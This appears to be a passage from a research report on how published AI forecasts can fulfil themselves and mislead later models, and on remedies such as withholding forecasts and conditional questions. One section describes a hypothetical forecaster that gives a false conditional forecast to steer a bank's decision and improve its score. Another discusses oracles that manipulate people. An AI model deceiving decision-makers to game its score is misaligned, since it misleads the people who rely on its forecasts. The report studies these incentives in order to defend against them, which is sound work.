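Real reactions are rarely this abrupt, but a small error still persists or grows wherever raising the forecast by one point raises the event's real chance by at least one point. The effect could be this strong over only part of the range, such as around the level at which lenders start to worry, even if forecasts have little effect elsewhere.

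### Counting the same evidence again

Forecasts can also become more extreme without influencing events. This is easiest to see with odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4:1, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

Suppose a question starts at even odds, and the available evidence favours "Yes" by 4:1. The first model uses this evidence and correctly forecasts 80%. The second model uses the same evidence and the first forecast. If it treats that forecast as separate evidence worth another 4:1, it arrives at 16:1, or 94%. If the third model makes the same mistake with both earlier forecasts, it multiplies 4 × 4 × 16 and arrives at 256:1, or 99.6%. The correct forecast is still 80%, because no new evidence has been added.

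Anchoring keeps a forecast close to an old number, while double counting pushes it beyond every published number. Double counting can also happen when the first forecast has no error. The odds grow more slowly if each model reads only the latest forecast, but the third model still reaches 64:1, or 98%.

The Brier score reveals the problem slowly. If events of this kind happen 80% of the time, forecasts of 80%, 94% and 99.6% have average scores of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. Even the 0.20 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Calibration reveals the problem much faster, because about one in 250 events forecast at 99.6% should fail to happen, but one in five does.

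### When outcomes arrive too late

A successor could therefore learn to correct anchoring and double counting if it saw enough outcomes. A few dozen resolved questions would be enough to show that events this source forecasts at 99.6% happen about 80% of the time.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that such a correction can be exact in a simple model. Two agents hold different information and take turns stating a probability. One agent's report is too confident or too cautious, and is also drawn towards the number it has just heard. For example, its own information might justify 60%, but after hearing 80% it might say 75%. A third party that knows both the 80% and the 75% can recover the 60% if it trains on enough outcomes with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. A reader who sees only the 75% can't, because someone whose information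 justified 75% could have given the same forecast.

They also tested language models that had to solve mazes together, each seeing a different view of the maze. Exchanging stated probabilities was often no better than naming the best move, but it became consistently more useful after the researchers corrected the probabilities using past results. In both the proof and the mazes, the right answer didn't depend on what the agents said. This kind of correction can remove anchoring, but it can't show whether a forecast predicted an outcome or helped cause it.

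Outcomes can reveal errors in earlier forecasts, but some questions take years to resolve. If a site asks in 2026 whether something will happen by the end of 2040, and a new model arrives every year, more than a dozen successors may publish forecasts before the question resolves. Suppose each model averages the previous forecast with its own reading of the evidence. If those readings are accurate, the error halves with each model. If the models have little other evidence, they will mostly repeat the old number, and nothing will show that it was wrong until the question resolves.

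The track record on short questions may be a poor guide to this problem. Double counting can happen only when a question stays open while several generations of models forecast it. Tournament questions usually resolve within a few months, before a developer can train a new model on the old forecasts. Models would then have had few chances to double-count on these questions, which make up most of the resolved record, so good calibration on them would be weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. This is an inference, as nobody has compared the two kinds of question for this effect.

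Developers would get some corrections before 2040, because shorter questions on the same subject resolve sooner and a model can also detect that progress has been slower or faster than earlier models forecast. But the long-range questions that resolve early will all have the answer "Yes", as on the Calder site before its deadline.

### How far models share their errors

The harm from double counting depends on how independent the forecasts are. Several studies from 2026 measure how much models' errors overlap when they answer the same questions, or how readily models follow a number in their prompts. None of them involved training a model on an earlier model's forecasting record.

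In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) showed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with background, and asked for a single probability for each. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. GPT-4o and Claude had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.82. All three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

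The models may have memorized some of the answers, since the questions were old. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78. He cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3. He concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

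The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads for each of the same coin tosses, both will be 50 points too low on every head and 50 points too high on every tail. Their errors will have a correlation of 1 even though neither person is biased. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions, but the human range doesn't come from those questions.

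Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. He found 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasters do when news comes in, and the models' forecasts were in the same direction.

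The models' forecasts no longer had a statistically significant pull on the community's forecast once the analysis accounted for the truth. The community moved an estimated 0.23 points toward the models for every 10 points between its old forecast and theirs (p = 0.36), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight move away to a move of 0.7 points toward them. A study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimate. Detecting it reliably would take about 500 such questions.

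For two other reasons, this does not prove that people ignore AI forecasts. The community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better), so these forecasters had little to gain from copying a model. Spiro also collected the models' forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in early 2023, so the forecasters could not have read them. The test works only if earlier chatbots would have given similar forecasts.

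Finally, Spiro sorted the questions into five subjects to compare where people and models made errors. Before ChatGPT, people had overestimated in much the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across subjects. On technology, both were about 25 points too high. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation fell to −0.28, though one would expect it to rise if people had started to copy the models. Spiro suggests that the models had picked up old human biases from their training text.

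That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each correlation uses only five pairs of numbers, one per subject, and even 0.87 was not quite significant (p = 0.053). The later fall could easily have been due to chance. A few technology projects that unexpectedly failed could also have made both people and models look too optimistic.

If Spiro is right about inheritance, forecast echoes would be harder to identify. A successor that repeats its predecessor's 15% forecast might be copying it, or both models might have learned the same bias from the same newspapers.

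Copies of a single model also share most of their errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, set up a small simulated market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters:

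N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy on its own (70.2%). The paper's claim about a market of 1,000 agents comes from the same formula, which gives 1.4 for 1,000 copies. The largest market the researchers actually ran had 40 agents, and it also did no better than a single copy. For Spiro's three models, the formula gives about 1.2, although he gives 1.3.

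Models from different families had a lower correlation, 0.40. Begin and colleagues traced much of the overlap to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on ranked pairs of answers. In one pair of models with 8 billion weights, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters with the same method but ranked the answers by real outcomes. It is unknown whether the method also makes models more alike in that case.

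The market experiment used questions about common misconceptions, to which models are likely to give the same false answers, and none of the questions concerned the future. Its result is still a reason to be careful when counting forecasts. If a page lists ten bots at 80% and all ten run on one model, a successor should treat them as little more than one forecast.

### How readily models follow a number

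Some evidence exists on how a model behaves when it has a probability to copy. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chance that something would go well and the chance that it would go badly. The two answers should add to 100%. If a model gives an exam candidate a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing, the extra 10 points count as optimism.

In 15 control questions, the prompt stated the probability, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%". Every model repeated the number, and the average bias was zero. In 60 other scenarios, the models had to estimate the probability themselves. Fourteen models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points, and the other two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic, by 5 and 8 points.

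The prompt in the control questions gave 25% as a fact, so repeating it was the right answer. The result suggests that a supplied number can entirely replace a model's own judgement, and that the model's usual bias comes back as soon as the number is gone. It doesn't show that models would accept another AI system's forecast as easily as a stated fact.

The direction of that bias depended on how the developer had trained the model after pretraining. This later training made the model more optimistic in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and less optimistic in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. A successor could therefore add its own error, like the five points in the earlier calculation. These errors would build up if later models kept the same bias, and partly cancel if the bias changed direction from one model to the next.

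In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let models respond to one another in sequence, which is closer to a chain of generations. They created 48 songs and ran 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others' choices. The rest saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and every new recommendation changed the count for the next agent.

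The researchers ran eight sequences for each model with the songs in random order, and eight more with the most recommended songs at the top. The counts shifted the agents' choices far from those they made independently. With random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment in which people chose songs to download. With the most recommended songs at the top, it was about four times as large. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

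People had partly corrected themselves, with later choices matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human sequences. The models showed no consistent correction. More capable models followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human results when popular songs were at the top, but models that were less easily influenced didn't always correct themselves later.

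Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the human experiment is rough, because that experiment used real music and a different layout. Songs also have no eventual outcome from which the agents could have learned that an early favourite was a mistake. The agents' experiment is therefore much more like forecasting events in 2040 than forecasting events next month.

### Retraining on outcomes that a model has changed

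The closest measured case of a model learning from outcomes that its predecessor altered comes from medicine. Hospitals use statistical models to predict which patients will die or become seriously ill, and they update these models with recent patient records. By then, doctors have acted on the old model's predictions, so the records include the effects of those actions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls updating a model with such records "naive model replacement".

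Doctors use a score called EuroSCORE2 to judge the risk to heart patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that a new score fitted to today's patients would estimate their risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. But doctors usually want to know the risk before they act.

Clinical models learn from patients' details and outcomes, not from their predecessors' predictions. Studies of them can show how altered outcomes degrade a successor's performance, but not whether a successor learns to rely on a source or shifts its forecasts toward that source's numbers.

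Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a self-fulfilling prediction with real records from 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch from treatment to pain relief, and the patient dies. The researchers therefore relabeled such survivors as deaths in the data for the next model. They updated the model, used it on new patients and repeated the process dozens of times.

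In one experiment, researchers set the first model to raise a false alarm for 20% of the patients who would survive. After each update, they adjusted the model to keep the rate at 20% according to the altered records, but the true rate, measured against unaltered records, kept climbing. The altered records counted every false alarm as a correct prediction, so the next model learned to predict death for patients who were slightly less ill.

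The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed as the model predicted death for more and more patients. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. It stayed stable because the model still ranked the patients in roughly the right order. A successor that evaluated a forecaster by its ranking alone would not detect this change.

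The damage was smaller when doctors followed the model less often. The false alarm rate rose fastest when the researchers updated the model with only the newest records, and most slowly when they kept all the old ones, including those from before the first model. This may be somewhat reassuring about language models, because developers usually train them on many years of text, most of it from before AI forecasts were common. But on a new subject, there may be no older records to limit the damage.

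In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate self-defeating predictions. In these cases, the model correctly predicts that a patient will die unless doctors intervene, they do, and the patient lives. The records then link dangerous symptoms to survival. The researchers divided the data into ten periods and retrained the model after each one.

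In one of the study's tests, only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. Even so, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after a single retraining. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model had to raise a false alarm for 73% of survivors, up from 56%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate the risk. Some of the loss in performance may have come from the simulation's additional assumption that doctors would neglect a few patients whom the model had marked as safe. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a version of the study in October 2023. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) gives the study's range for the loss in specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, as 9% to 39%.

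Most of the decline came in the first one or two rounds, and performance then roughly levelled off. In Adam and colleagues' study, false alarms rose steadily, which looks more like a self-confirming error because each wrong prediction created evidence for the next.

Vaid and colleagues also found that a model can spoil the data for a later model that predicts something else. They simulated a model that warned of kidney failure, which often comes before death. Preventing some kidney failures also prevented some deaths, which changed the training data for a later model that predicted deaths. When half the correct warnings worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in that data disappeared. The later model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity dropped from 63% to 54%. Published forecasts about fuel suppliers could similarly distort what a later model learns about airlines, even if nobody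 had published a forecast about an airline.

Retraining can improve a model when its predictions have not affected the patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) used records from 2018 to 2023 to simulate predicting which emergency patients a hospital would admit. A model retrained every six months had an average AUC of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for one never updated.

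In the two studies that found damage, the researchers assumed how many outcomes the first model would change, then measured the effect on the next model. Real hospitals face the same situation. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version when researchers developed the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists this as a practical problem for the new version, because doctors may have acted on the old scores and kept some patients out of hospital.

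## What would prevent or reveal the problem

The developers of the new SPARRA score had to use records that the old score might already have altered. Developers of language models can instead change the training text, change how a model learns from it, or work with forecasting sites that are willing to withhold some forecasts. Nobody has published a test of these remedies on AI forecasts, so the evidence for them comes from related problems.

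### Removing forecasts from the training text

A developer could use a program to find and delete AI forecasts in the training text. A good filter would prevent a successor model from echoing an earlier model's 80% forecast, because the successor would never have trained on it. The filter would also remove the track record from which the successor might learn to trust AI forecasts too much.

Filtering forecasts out of the training data does not correct inflated confidence. Suppose 100 airlines like Calder Air would each have a 60% chance of failing without published forecasts, and the forecasts raise it to 80%. If the forecasts are deleted, the news still reports 80 bankruptcies. The successor model learns the 80% failure rate, and the text no longer contains any sign that forecasts raised it.

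The developer could delete the outcomes too, but then the successor would not know that Calder Air went bankrupt. The remaining events would also be unrepresentative, because forecasting sites ask about airlines in trouble. Suppose sites ask about 100 troubled airlines out of 1,000, and 18 of the 900 healthy ones fail. Without any forecasts, 78 of the 1,000 would have failed, or 7.8%. The full news record contains 98 failures, or 9.8%. If the developer deletes every airline that had a forecast, 18 failures among 900 airlines remain, or 2%. In this example, the deletion distorts the failure rate more than the forecasts did.

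Filters also miss some AI forecasts. A columnist may adopt an AI system's forecast without saying where it came from, and a market price may reflect bets by AI traders. Articles about tournament results would also remain, so the successor could still learn that AI forecasters are good, but it would lack the record it needs to judge how good they are and at what.

A milder filter would keep one complete record of each forecast and delete most of the repetitions. In the cake experiment, models needed thousands of documents to absorb a false claim, so deleting repetitions should weaken their effect while preserving the track record. The filter would not correct a track record that had improved because the forecasts influenced the outcomes.

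### Adding warnings

Developers could also leave the forecasts in and add a warning, such as "This forecast was public before the event and may have affected it." The earlier results on Negation Neglect are discouraging, because models learned false stories almost as readily from documents with emphatic warnings as from documents without them. The same thing happens with behaviour. Penman reports that when Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, it adopted the behaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the examples without labels.

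Short tags might work better. In the experiment with invented names, random tags changed how models learned, probably because the tags helped to predict the answers to other questions. By the same reasoning, the tags "published" and "withheld" would be useful to a model only if the training text showed that outcomes differed between the two, which requires sites to withhold some forecasts.

### Recording who said what

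LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to rewrite training text so that a model can't mistake a claim for a fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a named source said something at a given place and time. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts.

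The Calder Air page might become these two records:

- On 14 January, Model X stated on the forecasting site: "The probability that Calder Air will file for bankruptcy by 31 March is 80%."
- On 10 March, the site's staff stated: "This question has resolved Yes."

A third statement is that the bankruptcy happened. Its truth does not depend on what anyone said about it, and the model has to estimate its probability from all the records. Whenever a source makes a claim, the design requires the model to consider that the source may have made the claim because it is true.

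Training on contextualized text should help against forecast echoes. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet full of pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would start to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized text would only learn more about the people who make it. Similarly, a thousand copies of the 80% forecast would become a thousand records of people repeating one number. If the records also included what each forecaster had read, the model could avoid counting the same evidence twice.

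Contextualization is weaker against self-referential credibility. Bengio and colleagues include the source's identity partly so that the model can weight sources by their reliability, but a forecaster that influences events can look reliable without having any foresight. If 62 of 100 public forecasts from the random forecaster with an influence strength of 0.3 come true, a reader who considers only coin-tossing and foresight that is right 62% of the time should conclude that the record favours foresight by about 18 to 1. But influence explains the record exactly as well as foresight does, so more forecasts of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

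An ideal version of LawZero's system would be the second kind of reader, because it is designed to weigh many possible causal explanations. It would remain unsure about the forecaster unless other evidence helped, such as reports of passengers cancelling their bookings. The records could supply some of that evidence if their format also included whether the forecast was public before the outcome and how many people saw it.

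The design bars a training run from using the consequences of its own predictions as feedback. This removes a model's incentive to steer events, but it does not keep altered outcomes out of later training. If people later observe those consequences, developers may add them to the next run's dataset as ordinary records, which is how the Calder page would reach a successor.

Another program would have to rewrite all the training text, which would be expensive, and it would sometimes make mistakes. LawZero doesn't plan to start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning one on contextualized text could provide early evidence. They give requirements for the rewriting but don't yet have a finished algorithm. It is unclear whether the attribution would survive training any better than warnings do. LawZero is relying on a different training objective to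 preserve it.

### Changing what the model learns from a document

Penman's Epistemic Goggles change the training update rather than the text. In these experiments, fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The Goggles are small networks that take each document's gradient and the adapter's inputs and outputs, then correct the gradient before it changes the adapter. After training, the model answers questions without the Goggles.

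Penman trained the Goggles using two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, had a prompt that included a document and said that it was fictional. The other, the student, trained on the same document through the Goggles without being told that it was fictional. Penman then adjusted the Goggles to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's. After training on roughly 40,000 invented documents and four of the older Negation Neglect scenarios, the Goggles worked on documents about new subjects without further adjustment.

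A second version taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had planted the document as a test. The table shows the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Subject | Ordinary training | Training with warnings | Goggles: "fictional" | Goggles: "planted by Redwood" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
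| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 invented people and things | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

These are large improvements, and the model's scores on two general tests changed by no more than measurement error. The Redwood version is closest to what training on forecasts requires, because the model learned where a claim came from. In the dentist test, it named the source in 79% of the answers that rejected the story and never on neutral questions. But its answers about true facts related to the invented subjects changed slightly more than they did with ordinary training.

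Both versions train the model to treat the document as false. For a forecast, the model should instead learn something like "Model X gave this estimate in January, and Model X is right fairly often." The Goggles are trained to imitate a teacher, so the teacher must already give Model X's forecasts the right weight. If the teacher credits Model X with predicting outcomes that its forecasts helped cause, the Goggles will too. The method might therefore reduce forecast echoes, but it would not correct an inflated reputation or an inflated failure rate.

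Penman tested the Goggles method only on adapters for one model with 8 billion weights. Each new status or base model needs its own Goggles, which take about 190 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The Goggles also stop working if later training uses smaller steps than they trained with. A more direct method, which trains the student to match the teacher's answers while it learns the documents, did at least as well on the first two subjects (95% and 100%). But it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject, which would be impractical for millions of forecasts.

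### Withholding some forecasts at random

A site can find out how a forecast affects an event by comparing forecasts it publishes with forecasts it keeps secret. The idea comes from research on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a powerful oracle might choose its answers to manipulate people, and proposed a "counterfactual oracle".

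The counterfactual oracle gives its answer before anyone knows whether people will read it. With a small probability, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Since only hidden answers are scored, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which for a yes-or-no event means giving the base probability.

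*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the incentive with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The score depends only on the second world, so the oracle cannot raise its score by changing the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only inside the system's planning model. This version would not withhold real answers, but it would also produce no data that outsiders could use to check the system.

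Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 invented companies. A company earned its normal profit if the oracle's forecast stayed hidden, and 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast profit if people saw it. Publishing a forecast of 6 for a company that would normally earn 6 therefore raised its profit to 7.8. A small neural network trained only on hidden forecasts learned the normal profits, and its error on those cases fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, because publishing a forecast changed the profit.

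By the same formula, a company with a normal profit of 6 earns 10.5 if the oracle publicly predicts 10.5. A model repeatedly retrained on the outcomes of public forecasts would instead settle on 10.5 and look perfectly accurate, although that is 75% above the normal profit.

A forecasting site could use the same method. It would randomly choose some forecasts to withhold until the events had resolved, and record which ones it had withheld. With the random forecaster, 62% of the events given 90% happen if the site publishes the forecast, and 50% happen if it doesn't. The influence strength is the difference between these frequencies divided by the distance from the base probability to the forecast:

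(62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.3

A standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting this difference with about 265 published and 265 withheld forecasts. For airlines whose failure rate rises from 60% to 80%, about 80 forecasts in each group are enough. But if α is only 0.05, the published frequency is 52%, and the site needs about 9,800 forecasts in each group. Collecting both groups would take about 65 tournaments of 300 questions each.

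The site could withhold fewer forecasts if it published more. With an α of 0.3, it would need 265 withheld forecasts and 265 published ones if it split them equally. If it withheld one forecast in ten, it would need about 150 withheld forecasts and 1,350 published ones.

The withheld forecasts would show how much foresight a forecaster has, and their outcomes would show the base probabilities. Withholding therefore helps against both self-referential credibility and inflated confidence. A developer could fine-tune a successor only on events whose forecasts the site had withheld, and so wouldn't have to rely on the successor understanding the labels. Withholding would do little about forecast echoes, since the successor could still copy the published numbers.

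One problem is that other forecasters may answer the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because people would then react to the second answer. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe two companies whose oracles both predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's, so together they can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast. On a page like Bright Line Watch's, which lists systems from three companies, withholding one forecast would show only what that forecast added to the other two. Measuring their combined effect would require all three companies to withhold forecasts on the same questions.

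Rubi and Johannes also point out that people who want an answer may ask again in different words. If one of the new answers becomes public, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without a forecast. They add that training only on hidden answers is slow and expensive, and wastes what a model could learn from the public ones.

Withholding a forecast can also do harm. If a site withheld the warnings for 10 of the dams in the earlier example, about nine would fail instead of two or three. A responsible site would not withhold forecasts on questions like this, so it would have no data on the warnings that most affect outcomes.

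### Asking about the response

Instead of withholding forecasts, a site can also ask a different question. Suppose a forecast affects Calder Air only through the fuel supplier's reaction. The airline has a 55% chance of failing if the supplier keeps giving it credit and an 85% chance if the supplier demands cash. Without a published forecast, the supplier has a one in six chance of demanding cash, so the airline's base probability of failure is 60%. Publishing an 80% forecast raises the chance of a cash demand to five in six and the airline's chance of failure to 80%.

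The forecast changes what the supplier is likely to do, but the conditional probabilities of 55% and 85% stay the same. A successor that learned both could use them for public and private questions, which would prevent inflated confidence. A forecaster with a good record on conditional probabilities would also deserve more trust. Echoes would still be possible, because a successor could copy an old conditional forecast.

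*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the advantage of conditional forecasts with a Covid-19 example. Suppose a forecast of many cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and therefore many cases. Neither forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever people do.

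They prove that this works in general when the response accounts for the whole effect of the forecast on the outcome and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. The Calder Air example fails the first condition if passengers also react to the forecast. It fails the second if the supplier has private information about which airlines are close to collapse, because airlines that face cash demands would then fail more often partly because the supplier picked the weakest ones.

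FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* points out that conditional questions measure correlation, not causation. The company says its AI can make causal forecasts for a single decision-maker when the forecaster has the full context and the decision is imminent and hard to reverse. The supplier's choice might meet those conditions, but the choices of thousands of passengers would not. FutureSearch says it has validated the system, but it is describing its own product.

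#### When a forecaster gains by steering the decision

Conditional questions create a problem if the forecaster is trying to improve its score. Suppose an airline has a 50% chance of survival if a bank lends it money and a 25% chance if the bank refuses, and the bank wants it to survive. An honest forecaster reports both numbers, the bank lends, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the airline has only a 20% chance with a loan, the bank refuses. The site then scores the forecaster on its honest 25% forecast for a refusal, and its average score improves to 0.19. Nobody finds out that the 20% forecast was false, because the bank never made the loan.

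This is a version of an example in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), which proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. A forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. It no longer benefits from steering the bank towards the easier case, because its rivals' accuracy improves too. Hudson proves that the bank can then identify its best option, and in a toy experiment this scoring removed manipulation that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

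Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast by its gap from the event's actual chance after publication, instead of by the outcome. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable. That chance is hard to estimate because a case like Calder Air's possible bankruptcy that spring plays out only once. If it could play out twice, independently and under the same forecast f, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) would on average equal the squared gap.

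#### "What if you answered 80%?"

LawZero's design more generally requires the model to be able to estimate how likely an event would be if it published q, for any probability q. In the dam example, it should estimate a 90% chance of failure if it publishes 0%, 52% if it publishes 52%, and 25% if it publishes 90%. A person who saw all three estimates could weigh the consequences before choosing what to publish.

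By default, the design favours a published forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. For the dam, that forecast is 52%, even though a 90% warning would prevent more failures. LawZero's proposed safety check compares the harm from answering with the harm from not answering. It would allow the 52% forecast, because without a forecast the chance of failure stays at 90%. Someone would have to tell the system that preventing failures matters more than publishing an accurate number.

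These questions could prevent inflated confidence, because they make the model distinguish the effect of a forecast from the underlying risk. But nobody can observe what would have happened to the same dam under a different forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues say answering such questions accurately remains an open problem.

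#### How good AI systems are at these questions

The Forecasting Research Institute earlier found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its newer test, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), uses the strategy game Freeciv, in which computer players build cities and fight wars. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what will be true 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and continue playing to see what that change causes.

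Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 pieces of gold. All nine models in the comparison improved slightly on average when the question mentioned the change, by 0.013 to 0.062. In a check on the wording, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real change of government. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to more than the wording. The 0.360 is hardly a sign of skill, though, since always answering 50% would have given a better score of 0.25.

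Even on the ordinary questions, the nine models' average scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so the game is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations that are too small to measure skill reliably. The tests also examine the effects of actions, not forecasts. The computer players follow fixed rules and don't read predictions.

### An experiment that could settle more of the question

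None of this shows whether a successor would learn to trust a forecaster whose accuracy came from influencing outcomes, or whether any of the remedies would prevent that. A fairly cheap experiment could test both. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that later information can leak into tests of AI forecasters in many ways, so the experiment should use invented events, whose outcomes a model can't have memorized.

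The experimenters would write two track records, each with 4,000 forecasts of 90% or 10%. In the foresight record, half of the events have a base probability of 56% and the rest 44%. The forecaster can tell the two groups apart but exaggerates the difference, and its forecasts don't affect the outcomes. In the influence record, every event has a base probability of 50% and the forecaster guesses at random. The experimenters treat half of its forecasts as published, with an α of 0.3, and half as withheld.

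| Events given 90% that happen | Published | Withheld | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight record | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Influence record | 62% | 50% | 56% |

The two records have the same overall success rate, so a reader can tell them apart only by knowing which forecasts were public. The experimenters would fine-tune four copies of one model, two on each record. Only one copy in each pair would have training data that includes notes on which forecasts were public. A fifth copy, trained on the same events with the forecasts shuffled, would show what the model learns from the documents alone.

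To measure trust, the experimenters would give each model new private forecasts of 90% and 10% from the same source and compare its answers. A model trained on the foresight record should answer 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. A model trained on the influence record should answer 50% both times, because a private forecast has no effect and the forecaster knows nothing about the outcome. A 12-point gap in that second model's answers would be a direct measure of self-referential credibility.

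Testing for copying requires a second stage of training, like the one in the tag experiment. Each model would train on new forecasts without outcomes, then answer questions that ask about the same events but don't mention the forecaster. Suppose the model trained on the foresight record gives answers 30 points apart for events that the earlier model forecast at 90% and 10%. The record justifies a gap of only 12 points, and the forecasts are 80 points apart, so the anchoring weight w is (30 − 12) / (80 − 12), or about 0.26.

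Calibration would be unusually easy to measure, because the experimenters set the true probabilities and could compare the models' answers with them. To test for inflated confidence, they should add a group of events that get only high forecasts, like the airlines, and later ask the models about similar events that have no forecast.

The most informative comparison is between the two models trained on the influence record. Without the notes, a 12-point gap would be understandable, because nothing in the text distinguishes influence from foresight. If the gap shrank towards zero with the notes, forecasting sites could protect later models with fairly little effort by recording what they published and withholding some forecasts. If it stayed near 12 points, the notes would help only developers who acted on them before training, for example by leaving out events whose forecasts had been public.

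The experimenters could then let each trained model forecast the next batch of invented events, use the same formula to decide the outcomes, and train another model on the results. A few rounds would test the whole loop, at least when the experimenters have chosen α themselves.
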